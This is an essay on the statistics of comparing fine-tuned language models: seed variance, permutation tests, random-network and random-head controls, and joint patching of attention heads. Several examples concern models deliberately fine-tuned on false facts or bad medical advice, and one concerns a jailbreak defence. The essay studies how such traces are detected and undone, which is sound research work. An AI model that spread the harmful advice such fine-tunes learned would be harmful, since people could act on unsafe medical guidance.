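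The random seed of a training run sets the starting values of the LoRA adapters and the order of the training examples. Call the data, objective and settings together a recipe. For any head, the average difference between one run of recipe A and one run of recipe B is

$$\bar d = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (v_A - v_B) + \text{noise from the choice of prompts},$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average over all possible runs of a recipe and $v$ is what this particular run adds. More prompts shrink only the last term. At the top head, that term has a standard deviation of 0.007 logits, whereas retraining both models shifts the difference by 0.060. Even if the two recipes had the same $\mu$, a pair of runs would differ by her 0.030 logits or more 62 per cent of the time. This is pseudoreplication again, because a claim about recipes rests on one run of each, however many prompts she uses.

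The head may even top her list *because* it varies so much between runs. When some heads vary more with the seed than others, those heads are the most likely to stand out in a comparison of two single runs.

### How much two runs of one recipe can differ

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA to reason in Greek. They built new datasets and compared the scores on 1,000 test questions. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed.

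| Seed | Average score | Logic questions | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had written down. They put the sampling error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and describe the training variance as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95 per cent interval, the ratio is nearer 2.5, since the interval corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7 points and the standard deviation of the three runs is 4.4. But with only three runs this estimate is rough, and the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points. That interval also assumes a normal distribution, and the scores give little support for one, since two are close together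 and the third is far below them.

Other measures barely differed between the three models. All of them reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. The spread between runs therefore depends on the measure, so the researcher can't use the spread in accuracy scores to estimate the spread for her attention heads.

Failed runs probably account for much of the spread in other studies too. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the 2019 language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. The standard deviation of accuracy (their tables call it a variance) was 0.07 points for recognising duplicate questions but 18.2 for SuperGLUE's version of RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Three runs near 84 per cent and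 two near 47, about what guessing gives with two possible answers, would produce that spread and the reported average of 69.6. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama-2 trained with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. Performance did not drop with one seed, dropped 11 per cent with another and collapsed entirely with a third.

Runs with similar accuracy can still disagree about individual examples. On WiC, a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was only 2.8 points, but two runs gave the same answer to just 79 per cent of the examples. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the point with MRPC, a paraphrase task, but their figures must contain an error. The runs averaged 90 per cent accuracy, so any two should both be right on at least about 80 per cent of examples, but the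 paper reports 52 per cent.

The makers of a published checkpoint may also have picked it as the best of many runs. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best run scored substantially higher than a single run would be expected to, especially on small datasets. A researcher who downloads two fine-tuned models may therefore be comparing the best of fifty runs of A with the only run of B.

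In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed their experiment around the variation between training seeds. They asked where language models get cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90 per cent survival" to one with "10 per cent mortality". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination, and scored every model on 32 biases. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did.

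They then compared the models' profiles over all 32 biases. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. The distances were 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data. They tested such groupings by shuffling the labels among the models 100 times. Only the grouping by base was significant on these profiles, which supports their conclusion that pretraining matters more.

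However, the test is poorly suited to showing whether instruction data matters at all. Shuffling the instruction labels across both bases mixes the large difference between OLMo and T5 into the null distribution, which can hide a smaller effect. Shuffling them only among models with the same base would keep that difference out, and three seeds per combination allow $20 \times 20 = 400$ such arrangements. In a more detailed analysis that scored each scenario separately, grouping by instruction data reached significance on two of three measures.

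The researcher's two models share a base model, so the strongest influence in this experiment can't account for differences between them. She has to distinguish the smaller effect of the fine-tuning data from the effect of the random seed.

### Comparing runs within and between recipes

The same-recipe control does this by training each recipe several times:

1. Train $K$ models with recipe A and $K$ with recipe B, all from the same base, changing only the seed within a recipe.
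2. Check how each model behaves, and deal with failed runs by a rule fixed in advance.
3. Run all $2K$ models on the same prompts and store each head's average value.
4. For every pair of models, compute the full map of differences, square the differences and average them over heads.
5. Subtract the average for within-recipe pairs from the average for between-recipe pairs.
6. Shuffle the recipe labels among the $2K$ models, repeat step 5, and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

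The squares in step 4 make the result easy to interpret. Leaving prompt noise aside, if the runs of the two recipes have variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ at some head, the expected squared differences are

$$\underbrace{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + (\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}_{\text{between recipes}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}_{\text{within recipes}}.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves the squared effect of the recipe. With three runs per recipe, there are nine between-recipe pairs and six within-recipe pairs. An ordinary t-test isn't appropriate for these 15 numbers because each model appears in five of them. Shuffling whole models in step 6 accounts for this dependence.

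If one of A's three runs collapsed, its heads would probably differ from the heads in the other runs and inflate the within-recipe differences. Dropping that run makes sense if the question is how successful runs of A and B differ. But if A collapses more often than B, that is also a difference between the recipes, and she should report it.

With only six runs, the shuffling can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if every between-recipe difference is many times larger than every within-recipe difference. There are 20 ways to assign three A labels and three B labels to six models. Swapping all the A and B labels gives the same result in step 5, so at least two of the 20 arrangements, the real one and its reverse, always give the real result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20.

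| Runs per recipe | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 48,620 | 0.00004 |

To test single heads, she can compare the two recipes' averages at each head. With a permutation test, a Bonferroni correction over 784 heads would require at least nine runs per recipe. If she instead records the largest $t$ statistic over all heads after each shuffle, as in the Westfall–Young method, four runs per recipe are formally enough. An ordinary t-test doesn't have this kind of minimum, but with three runs per recipe a head would need a $t$ of about 17 to pass the Bonferroni correction. The t-test also assumes that results are normally distributed across runs, and occasional collapses violate that assumption.

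It takes far more runs to have a good chance of detecting an effect than to make a low enough p-value possible. If the true effect of the recipe on her top head were 0.030 logits, she would need about 32 runs per recipe for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and nearly 100 with a correction for 784 heads. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same calculation for their accuracy scores. Their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40, which was more than they could run. The one accuracy effect they still believe in, 6.9 points, comes from comparing recipes over 15 separately trained models, with a permutation p-value of 0.0008. That effect is smaller than the gap between two of their seeds.

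*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 seeds per method, an adequate number of repeats. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored about two points higher in one of the models tested, and ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. The gap disappeared when the learning rates were tuned instead. Seed variation therefore didn't explain the original difference between the two recipes, but that difference depended on the learning rate as well as the method.

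In that study, pairing the two recipes' runs by seed made the interval wider, because the scores of runs with the same seed had a correlation of −0.36. With three seeds, pairing would also raise the smallest possible p-value from 0.1 to 0.25.

### Cheaper substitutes

Most researchers can't train 18 models. The most useful smaller control is one extra model, A′, trained with recipe A and a new seed. The researcher can then compare the map of A against A′ with the map of A against B. If 55 heads have p-values below 0.05 in the first map and 60 in the second, the second list is about as long as a new seed alone would produce. Two runs are too few to estimate how much any single head varies, but 784 heads together give a fair estimate of the typical variation. This control misses any variation specific to recipe B and can miss occasional failures. If one run in three goes wrong, two runs will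 both look normal 44 per cent of the time.

If she saved earlier checkpoints from the same run, she can compare them without any further training. But they share their starting adapters and most of their training history, so the differences between them will usually understate those between separate runs. Repeating the training with only the order of the examples changed has a similar drawback, because it leaves out the effect of the adapters' starting values.

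Repeating the training on a smaller model takes less compute, but it relies on the untested assumption that variation between runs is similar at both sizes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos treat their 7.7 points as a measurement of one configuration. Their model sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" blocks, and they leave open whether this makes it more sensitive to the seed.

Another option is to use a publicly released family of models, which provides many training runs without the need to train them yourself. Rivière and Trott used nine seeds of Pythia-14M, each at 154 points in training, to check whether their candidate heads arise at similar times and places. But the seeds vary the pretraining, so the models have no common base and their head numbers don't correspond. A bootstrap over prompts takes even less compute, but it doesn't capture training variation.

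### Heads across training seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Itzhak and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all measured behaviour. Itzhak and colleagues assumed that the seed changes a model's outputs without substantially changing its internal representations. Comparing two fine-tunes requires measurements of every head across repeated fine-tuning runs of one recipe, but no published study seems to have made them.

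The nearest evidence comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which defends against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get unsafe answers out of a model) by learning which attention heads to strengthen or weaken. Over three seeds and five models, two runs on the same model shared 74 per cent of their selected heads on average, where random selection would give 20 per cent. About a quarter of the selected heads therefore changed between runs, even though the average share of rejected attacks was almost the same as in the original runs, at 96.7 against 96.6 per cent. The overlap measures how consistently the procedure selects heads, not how much the same head differs between two fine-tunes, and a small change in a borderline head is enough to move it in or out of the selection.

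Attention heads also vary between pretraining runs. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to recall a code word from earlier in a text. The method for finding the responsible heads identified four in the first layer with one seed, and heads in the last three layers with the other five seeds. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers varied most between pretraining runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads also tended to matter more than the stable heads next to them.

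Fine-tunes of one base model should vary much less than this, because each head starts with the same weights in every fine-tune. If the pattern is similar, though, the researcher will need repeated runs most for the middle layers, and comparisons of whole layers may need fewer runs than comparisons of heads.

### The dead salmon and the random BERT

A well-known warning about maps with many cells comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of brain regions tested found regions whose activity appeared to track the photographs.

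*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence, and reduced each layer to its main directions of variation. A number of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. According to the paper, the correction was left out on purpose, and these correlations are not expected to survive one.

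Other misleading results survive any statistical correction. In the same experiment, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's activations) predicted the sentiment of reviews from the random BERT with better than trivial accuracy. The prediction would work on new reviews too, because a random network still turns different words into different vectors. Its averaged activations therefore depend on whether a review contains "wonderful" or "dreadful", and a probe can learn to use that difference. But it would be false to conclude that the network has learned to recognise sentiment. The paper also cites several studies in which circuit searches and related causal methods found plausible explanations in random networks.

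The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on $B$ randomised versions of the network. If $T$ measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{random}} \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

An appendix applies this to three uses of probes, with 100 randomised networks each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
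|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | every layer far better | no layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | accuracy highest in the middle layers | only the middle layers better |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | far better even before the first layer | the final layers clearly better |

The results for places show why the choice of null matters. The test randomised the layers but kept the trained token embeddings. Those embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The last layers therefore add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

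The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it looks, because failing to beat the null doesn't show that training made no difference. With 100 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would lower the threshold to 0.0042, which takes at least 239 networks to reach. The paper recommends as few as 20, which is enough only for a single test at 0.05. For a whole map, it would be better to build the null distribution from the largest value in each randomised network, as in the Westfall–Young method.

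### Random networks as a null for two trained models

A random network is usually a poor control for comparing A and B, because the researcher would learn nothing about her recipes from it. On a causal measure, almost any head that does something in a trained model will look important by comparison, since a network with random weights doesn't favour the correct answer and so has no behaviour for a patch to restore. On a measure such as weight distance, the real differences between A and B would look negligible, because two independent random networks differ at every head, probably by far more than two fine-tunes of one base.

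Random networks are still useful for checking the analysis. If her whole procedure, including the correction, produces a confident interpretation of two random networks, she shouldn't trust its interpretation of A and B.

*Dead Salmons* also lists milder forms of randomisation, such as resetting a single block. Adapted to fine-tuning, the options look like this:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can test |
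|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | the architecture | whether the analysis finds patterns in anything |
| A model with one block reset | all the other blocks | whether a result depends on that block |
| The base plus a random update as large as the real one | the base and the size of the change | whether any change of that size would do |
| A fine-tune on shuffled answers or random rewards | the base, the prompts and the amount of training | whether the content of the training mattered |
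| A second run of the same recipe | everything except the seed | whether the recipes differ by more than chance |

The random update is also too easy to beat, even when it is the same size as the real one. A rank-8 update to a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix responds only to the part of its input that lies in 8 of 3,584 dimensions. Eight dimensions picked at random contain on average 0.2 per cent of the input's squared length. Training tends to find directions that the prompts use, so the real update will change the outputs much more than the random one, whatever the model was learning.

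Training on meaningless feedback is a stronger control. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their Greek model further with reinforcement learning, the share of answers not in the requested form fell from 24 to 2.5 per cent. The share stayed flat in a control trained with random rewards, so the improvement depended on which answers were rewarded and not simply on more training. The researcher could run a similar control by fine-tuning the base on A's prompts with the answers shuffled. If a head changes just as much in that model, the change is probably due to the format or vocabulary of the prompts.

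Even with this control, she would need to repeat both training runs with different seeds, because the seed alone could make a head change more in A than in the shuffled version.

### Random heads from the same layers

Suppose she removes the five heads at the top of her list and A gets worse at the task. Removing any other five heads might also have made A worse. Xu's control is to remove the same number of heads from each layer, chosen at random from those that were not selected. Matching by layer matters because some layers contribute much more to the output than others.

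Xu applied this to heads that continue a repeated pattern. Each test sequence contains two random tokens in a row and later repeats the first, after which the model should predict the second. For three of the four models below, Xu selected heads whose attention to the right place was at least 50 times the baseline. In GPT-2, Xu selected heads by how varied their outputs became during training.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Without the selected heads | Without random heads |
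|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In OLMoE, removing random heads did 3.5 points of damage, compared with 4.8 for the selected heads. Xu suspects that these layers contain many other heads with related functions. Without the last column, OLMoE would look like the clearest success. In GPT-2, removing the selected heads did 2.8 times as much damage as removing random ones (the paper says about four times). The very low starting scores are another weakness. OLMo 1B gets only 20 of the 2,000 sequences right, so almost any disturbance could bring it close to zero.

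Each figure in the last column comes from a single random draw, so the table doesn't show how much the result would vary with other heads. In OLMo 1B, removing the random heads raised the number of correct sequences from 20 to 44. Removing a few heads can evidently help a model on these artificial sequences, possibly because those heads make more natural continuations more likely. Another draw from the same layers could have lowered the accuracy instead.

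Xu recommends five or more draws when the random effect is large or surprising, but considers one adequate here because the effects are small and all in one direction. That description doesn't fit the table, where accuracy falls by 3.5 points in OLMoE and rises in OLMo 1B. In any case, nobody can tell from one draw whether the effect is usually small. It is better to draw many sets and count how many do at least as much damage as the selected heads. With 19 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. For the three heads in Pythia 1B, one in layer 4 and two in layer 7, there are only

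$$7 \times \binom{6}{2} = 105$$

matched sets, so Xu could have tested them all. The researcher has far more sets to choose from, but testing 99 of them on 200 prompts takes 19,800 runs, an eighth of what patching every head costs.

One of Xu's other conclusions lacks this control. In the model that recalls code words, removing four first-layer heads that were essential with one seed also reduced accuracy with another seed, from 53 to 25 per cent. Xu infers that both models use the same four heads. However, the random heads for the second model came from its last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done similar damage. That seems likelier, because head numbers are arbitrary in separately pretrained models, and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16.

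Random heads matched by layer may also need to be matched on output size, because changing a head with a large output can disrupt the model more than changing its neighbours, regardless of the head's function. The researcher also needs to compare the heads on new prompts, because heads she chose for their large patching effects will almost inevitably have larger effects than random heads on the prompts she used to choose them.

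A second training run of A (A′) allows a fairer comparison. She can use the same rule she used for A and B to select the five heads that differ most between A and A′, then patch those heads from A into B on new prompts. If they close as much of the behavioural gap as her original five, her selection has only picked out heads that are influential in general or that vary a lot from run to run.

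## When small, scattered differences support a claim about mechanism

Suppose the researcher retrains A and B several times and still finds the same map of differences, with dozens of small ones in nearly every layer and no large one. A single change in one place can produce the same map, so the map alone doesn't show that training changed a mechanism spread over the whole network.

### Four explanations of one map

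The first explanation is noise. The true differences are negligible, and the map reflects the luck of the prompts.

Another is that training changed one early component, and the later heads differ only because they receive different inputs.

A third possibility is backup, where several components can do the same job. When the researcher disables one, the others make up for it, so each looks unimportant on its own even though the model needs at least one of them.

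Finally, the change may be truly distributed. Training altered many components slightly, and each makes its own small contribution to the behaviour.

| Explanation | The map on new prompts | Copying one early component from A into B | Removing one head from A | Patching more and more heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | does not repeat | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no better than random heads |
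| One early change, passed on | repeats | removes most later differences | large effect if it is the early component | one well-chosen component does most of the work |
| Backup | repeats | may close the gap, if that component is one of the backups | little effect | removal does little until it includes the last backup |
| Distributed change | repeats | leaves most differences in place | little effect | steady rise with the number of heads |

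A pair of models can fit more than one row, for example if an early change accounts for half of the behavioural gap and many small changes account for the rest.

Interpreting the ten largest differences can't separate these explanations, because under each of them a few of the top ten heads will seem relevant to the task. Under noise, the top ten are the heads with the largest chance differences. After an early change, they are the heads that respond most to the altered input. With backups, they may be whichever copies happen to be most active. In a truly distributed change, they are a tiny part of the total. If the true differences of 784 heads follow a normal distribution around zero, the ten largest make up only about 4.5 per cent of the sum of the absolute differences.

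### When no head is significant

An empty list of significant heads does not show that nothing changed. In the earlier example, 784 heads each added 0.002 logits more in A than in B, and together they accounted for the whole behavioural gap of 1.57 logits. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.1 logits across prompts, each head's difference is only 0.28 standard errors from zero, so a corrected test would almost certainly find none of them.

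One way to test for such a change without identifying individual heads is to add up the 784 differences on each prompt and run a single paired test on the 200 sums. If the heads vary independently, the average sum is about 7.9 standard errors from zero. The test is weaker if the heads are correlated, and it misses changes that raise some heads and lower others.

To detect small, scattered differences, she can split the prompts into two halves, compute each head's average difference in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across heads. Noise alone gives a correlation near zero. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.035, as in the earlier examples, two halves of 100 prompts should give a correlation of about 0.11, which is about three standard errors above zero if the heads are independent. If the heads are correlated, she can instead compare the result with the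 correlations she gets after randomly flipping the signs of whole prompts' differences. A positive result shows that the two models differ in some heads, in a pattern that repeats on new prompts of the same kind.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, got much further using an average difference that isn't tied to any particular head. They collected 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts, recorded the residual stream halfway through the network at the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two models at each position across the texts.

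They interpreted these average vectors by converting them into the tokens the vectors most resemble. They also added the vectors back to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which made its output resemble the training data. A language model acting as an investigator received the results and had to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. It identified the broad topic for 91 per cent of the fine-tunes when it could also send five prompts to both models. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified the topic for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. Other language models graded the answers, and changing the grader made little difference.

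The vector also had a causal effect. Let $\bar\delta$ be the average difference and $P = \bar\delta\bar\delta^\top / \lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2$ the projection onto its direction. Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation $h^{\text{ft}}$ by

$$P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}},$$

which gives it the base model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else alone. In three small models, this made predictions on the fine-tuning texts worse. In two of the three, it made predictions on ordinary text better, which suggests that the fine-tunes had learned to lean towards their topic everywhere.

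None of this shows which component is responsible, since the vector could come from one earlier head or MLP block or from hundreds. The trace may also be specific to narrow training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it, and broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace, so the average difference between two broadly trained models is probably less informative.

### Why the effects of single heads need not add up

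Once the researcher has shown that the map isn't noise, they might patch each head from A into B separately and add up the share of the gap that each one closes. Adding the shares works only if the heads contribute independently. The table shows three invented pairs of heads that behave differently.

| How the two heads work | First head patched | Second head patched | Both patched |
|---|---|---|---|
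| Each adds its own contribution | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The answer needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the single effects would give 0.5, 0 and 2. Write $E(S)$ for the effect of patching a set of heads $S$ together. The error for a pair is then the interaction

$$E(\{i,j\}) - E(\{i\}) - E(\{j\}),$$

which is 0 in the first row, 1 in the second and −1 in the third.

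Removing heads reverses the results in the last two rows. If either head is enough, removing one from A has no effect and removing both destroys the behaviour. If both are needed, removing either one destroys it. The same head can therefore look essential in one experiment and irrelevant in the other.

Heads that work in sequence also fall into the third row when she patches them from A into B. Patching the early head lets the later one recompute its output correctly, and patching the later head inserts the correct output directly. This probably explains why the shares of two groups of heads in Prakash and colleagues' study added up to more than the whole gap.

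Interactions can arise even when no information passes between the heads. Suppose that B's logit for the wrong answer is 1 higher than its logit for the right one, and that patching any of three heads adds 0.4 to the right answer's logit. Only patching all three corrects the answer, so a researcher who patches one head at a time and counts corrected answers would give each head a score of zero. Interactions can also arise when a researcher disables one component and later ones change their output in a way that restores the answer, as sometimes happens. This is known as the Hydra effect.

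The 784 heads form more than 300,000 pairs, and interactions can involve three or more heads. Testing every combination is infeasible, so the researcher has to choose a set of heads and test it as a whole.

### Testing a set of heads

A useful test separates the choice of heads from the measurement of their effect:

1. Divide the prompts into a selection half and a test half, keeping all prompts with the same template or question together.
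2. Rank the heads by their patching effect on the selection half.
3. On the test half, patch the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on from A into B, each set together.
4. Patch the same sets from B into A.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many random sets of the same size from the same layers.

Measuring the selected effects again on new prompts removes the exaggeration that comes from selecting large effects. Splitting the prompts by template or question matters because a head may respond to one particular wording, and a second prompt with that wording would seem to confirm the head's importance.

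Let $F_{\text{in}}$ be the share of the gap that closes when she patches a set $S$ from A into B, calculated as for a single component. The reverse patch gives

$$F_{\text{out}} = \frac{s_A - s_{A \leftarrow B}(S)}{s_A - s_B},$$

where $s_{A \leftarrow B}(S)$ is the score of A with B's outputs for the set. Suppose $F_{\text{in}}$ is 0.8 and $F_{\text{out}}$ is 0.1. A's version of the heads is enough to repair most of B, but A hardly needs it, which suggests that A has a backup. With the values exchanged, A needs these heads, but they can't do the job in B without help from other components.

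The results for larger and larger sets of heads show how widely the change is spread. If eight heads close 90 per cent of the gap and sixteen close 92, a few heads are enough to close most of it. If all 784 heads contributed equally and independently, eight would close 1 per cent, 392 would close half, and the selected sets would do no better than random sets of the same size.

Joint patching still doesn't distinguish a head that itself changed from one that passes on an earlier change. To separate the two, the researcher can copy only the earliest differing components from A into B and check whether the later differences shrink. She can also patch an early head while holding the later heads at B's original values. If the effect disappears, it passed through those later heads.

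### Measuring concentration

A common way to summarise a map in one number is

$$C = \frac{\left(\sum_h s_h\right)^2}{\sum_h s_h^2},$$

where $s_h$ is the size of the effect at head $h$, ignoring its sign. (With signs, positive and negative effects would cancel in the upper sum.) If one head has the whole effect, $C$ is 1. If ten heads share it equally, $C$ is 10, and 784 equal heads give 784.

Sampling noise badly distorts this number. A map of pure, normally distributed noise has a $C$ of about 499. Suppose one head has a true difference of 0.30 standard deviations and the other 783 have none.

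| Prompts | $C$ for a single real difference |
|---|---|
| 200 | 494 |
| 10,000 | 255 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 |

The correct value of $C$ is 1, but with 200 prompts the map looks as spread out as pure noise, because 783 small errors add up to far more than one real difference. A real change spread across the components, with normally distributed differences, would also give about 499. $C$ is therefore useful only when the researcher has measured each effect precisely, and she should report it alongside the value from sign-flipped data.

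Even an exact $C$ counts the places where the models differ rather than the causes of those differences. If one early change alters forty later heads equally, $C$ is about 40 even though there is only one cause. Joint patching is more informative because it directly measures how many heads it takes to change the behaviour.

### Seventeen heads in a model that gives bad medical advice

An exploratory 2026 comparison applied several of these tests to a LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to give bad medical advice. It built on function vector research, in which researchers copy the outputs of attention heads from a prompt demonstrating a task into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model then performs the task. The comparison instead kept the prompt the same and copied head outputs from the original model into the fine-tune.

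The search covered 1,008 units, consisting of the 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, eight per block. It had four steps:

1. Rank all units by how much the adapter changed their weights, and keep 200.
2. Patch each of these alone, and keep those that clearly move the model towards safe answers on multiple-choice medical questions.
3. Check the survivors on general science questions, to exclude patches that damage the model.
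4. Add the remaining units one at a time, keeping each only if the whole set improves and the science score stays within a limit.

The search ended with 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices. The final test used written answers to 36 other medical questions. A language model rated the answers without being told which version had written each one.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
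|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tune with the 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tune with three safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tune with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tune told to be careful | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The patch closed 89 per cent (24/27) of the gap in safe answers. The questions and the type of answer were both new, so the selection can't explain this result. With only 36 questions, the true share of safe answers could plausibly lie between about 59 and 86 per cent.

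The control with random heads is weaker. Seventeen units drawn at random improved the multiple-choice score by 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the selected heads. But this was apparently a single draw, it came from the whole network instead of layers 12 to 19, and it has no published ratings of written answers. The selected heads also raised the score by 4.3 logits on science questions, where accuracy was already 100 per cent. Part of their effect may therefore be a general tendency to favour correct answers, as the experimenter acknowledged.

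The baseline in the fourth row of the table is surprisingly strong. Adding three example answers to the prompt, which requires no access to the model's weights or activations, produced only four fewer safe answers out of 36 than the patch, a difference that could easily be luck. The patch left one unsafe answer where the baseline left nine, which is harder to attribute to chance ($p \approx 0.01$ in a test that ignores the pairing of questions). The baseline shows that the fine-tuned model could still give good advice and needed only the right context. Restoring good advice by patching heads therefore doesn't show that training had damaged those heads.

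No result is available for the reverse patch, from the fine-tune into the original model. The experimenter instead added a single direction to the original model, the average difference between the two models' activations on medical prompts. This lowered the preference for safe answers on multiple-choice questions from 25.1 to −0.2 logits, whereas a random direction of the same size lowered it only to 19.9. But the multiple-choice score was a misleading guide to what the model would write. When it wrote its own answers to 15 questions, adding the direction raised the number of unsafe ones only from zero to two, and the random direction produced one.

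It is also unclear whether training changed the 17 heads. The published description places the adapter in the output matrices of the MLP blocks. If it was only there, all 784 heads had the same weights in both models, and the 17 heads only passed on changes made elsewhere. But then the adapter-based ranking would have had no basis for keeping any particular head, so the ranking is hard to reconcile with the published placement of the adapter.

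Even if the adapter did change the heads, the first step discarded 808 units without patching them, and the size of a unit's weight change poorly predicted its effect on behaviour (rank correlation −0.167). The search also added units one at a time, so starting with a different head might have led to a different set that works equally well.

A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first stopped at five units and had little effect. After trying 13 settings of the limit on science scores, the experimenter obtained 14 units. These raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. This suggests the method can work on more than one model. But each model had only one fine-tune, so the result could depend on the training seed.

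In Qwen, the evidence rules out noise and makes an evenly distributed change unlikely, because 17 of the 1,008 units were enough. It doesn't show whether the heads themselves changed, whether they pass on an earlier change, or whether the 17 units are one of several sets that would each have been enough.

### One set of heads for several biases

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides stronger evidence about a shared set of heads. The paper studies how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. The hint might be a user's opinion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example with a wrong label.

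They first reset each head's output on its own to its value from the prompt without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many of these switched answers this undid. Then they reset the top eight or sixteen heads together, mostly on cases they had not used for the ranking.

| Model | Undone by the top 8 | Undone by the top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
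| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

A few heads carry most of the effect in the first three models, but it is spread more widely in the last one. Random sets of eight heads undid between 2 and 5 per cent on average. The published maximum of 8 per cent doesn't show what the best fixed set could do, because the experiment drew a new random set for every case. In the smaller Gemma-2-2b, the control used 30 fixed sets, which undid 4 per cent on average, though one reached 29 per cent. The selected heads undid 89 per cent on the same cases.

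Selection and testing were not fully separate. In Llama, two of every ten test cases had also been used to select the heads. This hardly affects the result, because even if the patch undid all of those, it must have undone about 90 per cent of the others. More generally, information could leak from selection to testing because a test case could share its question with a selection case that had a different type of hint.

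Gupta and colleagues also selected heads using three types of hint and tested them on the fourth. These heads undid 81 to 98 per cent of the switched answers in Llama and 60 to 75 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, which is good evidence that the hint types share heads. The leak remains, because the same questions can still appear in both selection and testing. Splitting the data by question would have removed it, but it is unlikely to explain such large effects when random heads undo 1 to 6 per cent.

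Results for single heads look very different from those for the whole set. In four of five models, removing the best of 40 to 50 candidate heads reduced the switching rate by at most one percentage point more than removing a random head. In OLMo-2-7B, resetting one head undid about half of the switched answers, but removing it lowered the switching rate only from 58 to 48 per cent. Removing it also reduced accuracy without a hint from 100 to 83 per cent. The two effects can differ greatly because resetting inserts an output that supports the correct answer, while removal takes away whatever support the head was giving that answer.

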